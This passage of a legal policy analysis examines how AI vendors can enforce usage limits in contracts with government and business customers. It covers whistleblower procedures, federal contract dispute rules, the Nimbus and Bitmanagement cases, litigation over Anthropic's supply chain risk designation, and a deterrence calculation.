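The contract could make a breach of its limits a valid subject for a report, even if the conduct was lawful. It could then set out a procedure:

1. It names a cleared official in the inspector general's office, a cleared auditor and a cleared lawyer at the vendor. The Department agrees in advance that all three need to know about possible breaches.
2. The engineer may contact any of them without permission from the unit or the vendor. Reporting does not pause the operation, but the official can warn the commander immediately if lives are at risk.
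3. The recipient acknowledges the report within seven days and tells the engineer within 60 days whether the use broke the limit.
4. The vendor may not punish the engineer for an honest mistake, and the Department may not ask it to. An official outside the engineer's chain of command reviews any action against the engineer's clearance in the following two years.
5. If the engineer receives no answer in time, or has good reason to think the answer is wrong, the inspector general's office arranges a secure meeting with cleared staff of the armed services committees.

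The parties could also agree on an unclassified notice that gives only the clause number and the status of the inquiry. The vendor's uncleared executives would then know that someone was investigating a possible breach of the surveillance limit, but not where or against whom. The notices should go out in quarterly batches, because a notice sent the day after a raid could reveal what the military had used the model for.

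A contract cannot protect the engineer as fully as a statute could. It cannot make the courts review the loss of a security clearance, and the Department might refuse the whole procedure. But the vendor does not need the Department's consent to promise, in its own employment contracts, that it will not punish engineers who report a suspected breach through lawful channels, that it will pay for their lawyers, and that it will give them unclassified work at the same salary if they lose their clearance.

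## What a vendor can do after finding a breach

Once an audit or an engineer's report has shown that a customer broke a limit, the vendor can usually stop service the same day if the customer is a business. If the customer is a US agency, the vendor may have to keep supplying it for months or years while someone else decides whether there was a breach.

### When the customer is a business

Suppose a vendor learns that a bank's loan officers have been approving a model's recommendations without reading the files. Anthropic's public policy allows it to suspend a customer on suspicion alone, so it could act before the bank replied. Ending the contract usually takes longer, because business contracts commonly require notice and give the customer time to fix the problem, often 30 days. The bank can sue if it considers the suspension unjustified, but the service will probably stay off in the meantime,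 and the contract may limit what the bank can recover.

The ability to suspend a bank's access to a model gives the vendor a lot of power, and a mistaken suspension would also hurt people waiting for loans. A vendor would probably warn a large customer first, if only to avoid losing it. The bank can protect itself by having a second vendor's model ready.

### Standard federal contracts

Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, points out that the US government, unlike an ordinary customer, can end a contract for its own convenience and order changes to the work. The vendor normally can't do either. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts, a vendor in a dispute typically has to keep working and seek compensation later. Tillipman describes this kind of enforcement as "primarily reactive, not preventive."

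Under GSA's standard terms for commercial products and services (GSAR 552.212-4(w)), a supplier may not "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend" the government's rights "except as allowed by this contract." A supplier that believes an agency has broken the license must pursue its legal claim "while continuing performance." A court may order the agency to stop an activity only where a statute explicitly provides for such an order.

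The words "except as allowed by this contract" could still give the vendor a right to suspend. In the clause, "this agreement" means the vendor's license terms, while "this contract" appears to mean the government contract that includes them. A right to suspend that appears only in the license would therefore probably fail, but the agency could agree to one in the contract itself. The vendor should also check which rules its contract uses, because GSA (2026) was reorganizing them in July and let contracting officers decide whether to apply changes to existing contracts.

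A dispute under these rules goes first to the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract at the agency accused of the breach. The officer generally has 60 days to decide a claim or, if it exceeds $100,000, to say when a decision will come. A vendor that loses can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the US Court of Federal Claims within a year. An appeal can take years.

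The vendor can ask for an interpretation of the contract rather than money. For example, it could ask for a ruling that a search of 3,000 Americans' location records broke the sample clause. Even if the ruling came long after the search, the agency could no longer plausibly claim that the clause allowed it to repeat the search.

### Other transaction agreements and integrators

The Contract Disputes Act, which sets out this process, does not cover other transaction agreements. Under those agreements, Tillipman explains, the vendor has only the termination rights and dispute procedures it negotiated. A vendor the Pentagon badly needs might obtain a right to suspend and a neutral arbitrator. A vendor with less leverage might sign an agreement with no dispute procedure and then have to argue about which court could hear its case.

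If the vendor sells through an integrator, its contract is with the integrator, which still owes the agency a working platform. The vendor may be entitled to stop supplying the integrator, but that might not stop the forbidden use. Anthropic, for example, could not shut down the copies of Claude already running on military systems, so it could only have refused to supply the next version.

| Type of deal | Who may stop the service | Who must keep performing | Who decides a dispute | How long it may take |
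|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business contract | The vendor, often at once | The vendor, unless it has a right to suspend | A court or arbitrator | Hours to suspend; months or years to settle a lawsuit |
| Standard federal contract | The agency; the vendor only if the contract allows it | The vendor | The contracting officer, then a board or court | About 60 days or more for a first decision; often years on appeal |
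| Other transaction agreement | Whoever the agreement names | Whoever the agreement names | Whatever forum the parties chose | Depends on the agreement |
| Sale through an integrator | The vendor may be able to cut off the integrator | The integrator, for the agency | Usually a court or arbitrator, for the vendor's dispute with the integrator | Depends on their contract; an installed copy may keep running |

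A vendor's right to terminate the contract may also be of little use in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he warned Anthropic to help during the phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences." Even if a vendor does manage to terminate, the forbidden use has already happened, and the customer loses the permitted uses too.

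### Israel's Nimbus contract

A customer can also negotiate a contract that bars the vendor from suspending service. Google and Amazon have provided cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021 under a contract called Project Nimbus. The Guardian and its Israeli partners reported in October 2025, based on leaked Israeli government documents, that the contract bars the companies from cutting off Israeli agencies, even for violating the companies' terms of service.

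Google disputes the suggestion that its rules do not apply to the Project Nimbus contract. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract* quotes a company spokesperson as saying Google had been "very clear" about the terms of service and acceptable-use policy that govern the contract.

Both accounts could be right, because a policy can prohibit a use while the contract prevents the vendor from suspending service over it. The companies could still complain or perhaps seek damages, but they could not cut off service, as Microsoft did in September 2025 when it disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions. A vendor negotiating with a government should therefore ask which document prevails if its usage policy conflicts with the customer's right to continued service.

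### What the Navy paid Bitmanagement

A vendor that cannot suspend service may still be able to claim money. The German company Bitmanagement did so after the Navy copied its graphics program without properly tracking its use. Crowell & Moring's *Stopped in its Tracks* (2021) reports that the Navy made 429,604 copies after paying for 119.

Bitmanagement's license to the Navy was implied, meaning that the court inferred its terms from how the two sides had dealt with each other. The appeals court found that the Navy had infringed the copyright but held that Bitmanagement could not charge for every installation. If the company did not choose the fixed damages available under copyright law, the trial court had to base damages on how far the Navy's actual use exceeded what the license allowed.

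The trial court calculated damages by estimating the price the Navy and Bitmanagement would have negotiated for the extra use. It based that price on a combination of licenses for individual users and licenses that users could share, and awarded Bitmanagement $154,400.

Mondaq's *Lower Court Instructed to Look at Actual Usage in Determining Damages Award* puts Bitmanagement's claim before the trial judge at $155.4 million. On appeal, the company argued for more than $85 million, or $200 for each computer, according to the law firm Vorys. The award was about 36 cents a copy, less than 0.2% of what Bitmanagement sought on appeal. Crowell & Moring's *Federal Circuit Affirms COFC Decision Limiting Infringement Damages* (2025) reports that the appeals court upheld the award in January 2025. By then the case had lasted more than eight years, according to Wilson's *4 Lessons For Contractors From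 The Bitmanagement Saga* (2025).

Bitmanagement could not have obtained an injunction ordering the government to stop using its program, because federal law gives copyright owners only a claim for money when the government infringes. The appeals court, quoted by IP Update, instructed that the company was entitled only to "reasonable and entire compensation as damages." The government can therefore keep using a program it needs and pay for it later.

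An AI vendor could recover even less than Bitmanagement, whose program had a market price. A vendor that refuses to sell mass surveillance has no price for it, so a court might use the vendor's usual charge for calls to the model. If the search of 3,000 people's records took 3,000 calls at two cents each, the damages would be $60. Copyright law might not help if the vendor hosts the model, because the agency sends prompts to the software without copying it. The vendor would then have to sue for breach of contract and prove a financial loss.

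### Two courts on a vendor that insists on limits

The government may also retaliate. The dispute in the Anthropic litigation was over whether the Department could label the company a supply chain risk. Nobody disputed that it could stop buying Claude.

On August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation. That designation relied on a law about the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the court held that Anthropic did not fit the description. It also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand and had retaliated against it for publicly criticizing the administration.

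The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had privately refused the government's terms. The court was unconvinced because the limits had applied for two years, during which the Department praised Claude and granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. This reasoning protects a vendor's public arguments more clearly than its contractual limits. A vendor that refused in private might have a weaker free-speech claim, but it could still argue that it was not an adversary.

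The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, on which that designation relied, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, gave these reasons:

- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and they had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once.
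- A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.
- The law does not require a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions," but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."
- The Department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

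According to Bot Mutiny, the majority also let the Department make what it called "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by its main contractors. That makes it harder for a vendor to argue that the Department should have excluded only the disputed uses.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage," point to deliberate subversion through deception, and that Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions." She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

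CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares this concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It notes that the majority took "deny" to mean only "to decline to grant or allow." On that reading, a vendor that openly enforces a limit could count as a risk.

The most worrying part of the ruling for a vendor that wants to verify compliance is its treatment of the dispute over the overseas operation. The majority did not hold that asking about a use is itself a supply chain risk, but it counted the resulting uncertainty in the Department's favor. A vendor that asks an integrator about a particular raid now takes a legal risk as well as a commercial one. A routine third-party audit should be safer, because the vendor asks nothing about any one operation and the auditor cannot switch the model off. No court has yet ruled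 on whether that difference matters.

The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law. But the two courts disagreed about whether the government was retaliating for speech or reacting to a contract term.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided, and the designation remains in effect in the meantime.

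### The government's concern about relying on a vendor

A commander who has built an operation around a model cannot replace the model quickly. Under Secretary Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations." According to Lawfare, the government also feared that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's own moral views could endanger troops and civilians.

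Anthropic has no access to installed copies, which addresses the fear that it could shut them down remotely. But the Department also needs new versions, and its tests may not reveal how each one will behave in every situation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that "This is a fundamental black box" is how Judge Neomi Rao put it at the May hearing.

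Judges may also hesitate to interfere during a war. In April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation while it heard the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Department obtains vital AI technology in wartime.

These are good reasons to oppose a vendor's right to cut off service suddenly, but weaker reasons to oppose a written complaint or an orderly exit. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another vendor if the two sides could not agree.

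### Responses short of cutting off service

A contract could allow the vendor several smaller responses. Suppose an auditor finds that one team used the model to search those 3,000 Americans' location records. The vendor would first send a notice identifying the clause and the period, and the Department would have 14 days to explain. Some cases would end there, for instance if a court had authorized the search.

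If the explanation was inadequate or never came, the Department would have to switch off one function, such as the connection between that team's model and the location database. Translation and logistics would continue. The Department or its integrator would make the change, so the vendor would not need access to the network. A named senior official could postpone the shutoff for 72 hours at a time if lives were at risk, and the auditor would record each postponement.

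The auditor would also refer the finding to the inspector general and the armed services committees, so someone outside the chain of command would know about the breach even if the vendor kept quiet to protect its contract. A referral does not interrupt an operation, so the Department has less reason to object to it.

Damages are harder to arrange. The Anti-Deficiency Act prohibits agencies from promising money that Congress has not provided, and GSA's terms cancel any vendor clause that would violate it by requiring the government to pay future penalties or costs. An open-ended fine would therefore probably fail. A fixed sum that the agency set aside when it signed the contract might be allowed, especially if it covered a real expense such as a follow-up audit. But GSA's terms make the vendor pay for audits it requests, so the parties would have to draft such a clause carefully.

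As a last resort, the vendor could leave after a transition period. Trump gave the Department six months to stop using Claude, but Michael estimated in September that the transition was only about 90% complete. Nine to 12 months would be more realistic, unless the Department kept a second vendor's model ready. The vendor would keep the forbidden function off throughout the transition.

The Department might refuse some of these terms. A vendor with little bargaining power should probably ask first for notice, an explanation and referral, which burden the Department least.

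### When a limit deters

A customer tempted to break a limit can compare its gain with what it expects to lose. The limit deters the customer only if:

chance of detection × chance that someone acts × cost of the consequence > gain

In the earlier example with one million sessions, an auditor with a good classifier had a 91% chance of finding at least one of 50 breaches. If the vendor acts on only 10% of the breaches it learns about, the chance of a consequence is 0.91 × 0.10, or about 9%. To deter the customer, the loss from that consequence must be about 11 times the customer's gain.

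| Chance of detection | Chance that someone acts | Chance of a consequence | How many times the gain the consequence must cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 10% | 9% | 11 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| 26% | 50% | 13% | 8 |
| 91% | 50% | 46% | 2.2 |
| 91% | 90% | 82% | 1.2 |

If the vendor acts on only one in 10 of the breaches it detects, raising the detection rate from 91% to 100% would raise the chance that a breach leads to action only from about 9% to 10%. An audit that detects 26% of breaches would deter more if someone acted on half of those it detected, because the chance would then be 13%. Small penalties also do little to deter breaches. At a 9% chance, an award the size of Bitmanagement's would have an expected cost of about $14,000, which many agencies would pay for something they wanted.

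The 10% figure is only an illustration, but vendors have strong reasons not to act. Anthropic's agreement with the Department was worth up to $200 million, but the company told the California court that all the government's penalties together could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions. A vendor may also expect a rival to replace it. Tillipman quotes Altman telling OpenAI's employees that at least one other company, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

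The contract could make action more likely by taking the decision away from the vendor. If the Department automatically had to switch off the function when the auditor found a breach, the vendor's sales staff could not choose to ignore it.

The calculation is different for one analyst who makes a single forbidden search. In the same example, the classifier has an 80% chance of flagging the session, and the auditor reads 300 of the 5,040 flagged sessions, so the chance that the session is flagged and read is about 5%. If someone acts on 10% of the breaches found, the analyst has about a 0.5% chance of facing a penalty, which would have to be about 210 times as large as the gain to deter the search. Losing a job or a clearance might deter an analyst who is curious about a neighbor. But an officer who believes the search will prevent an attack may consider the gain greater than any penalty,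 so the contract would have to require technical controls that block such searches.
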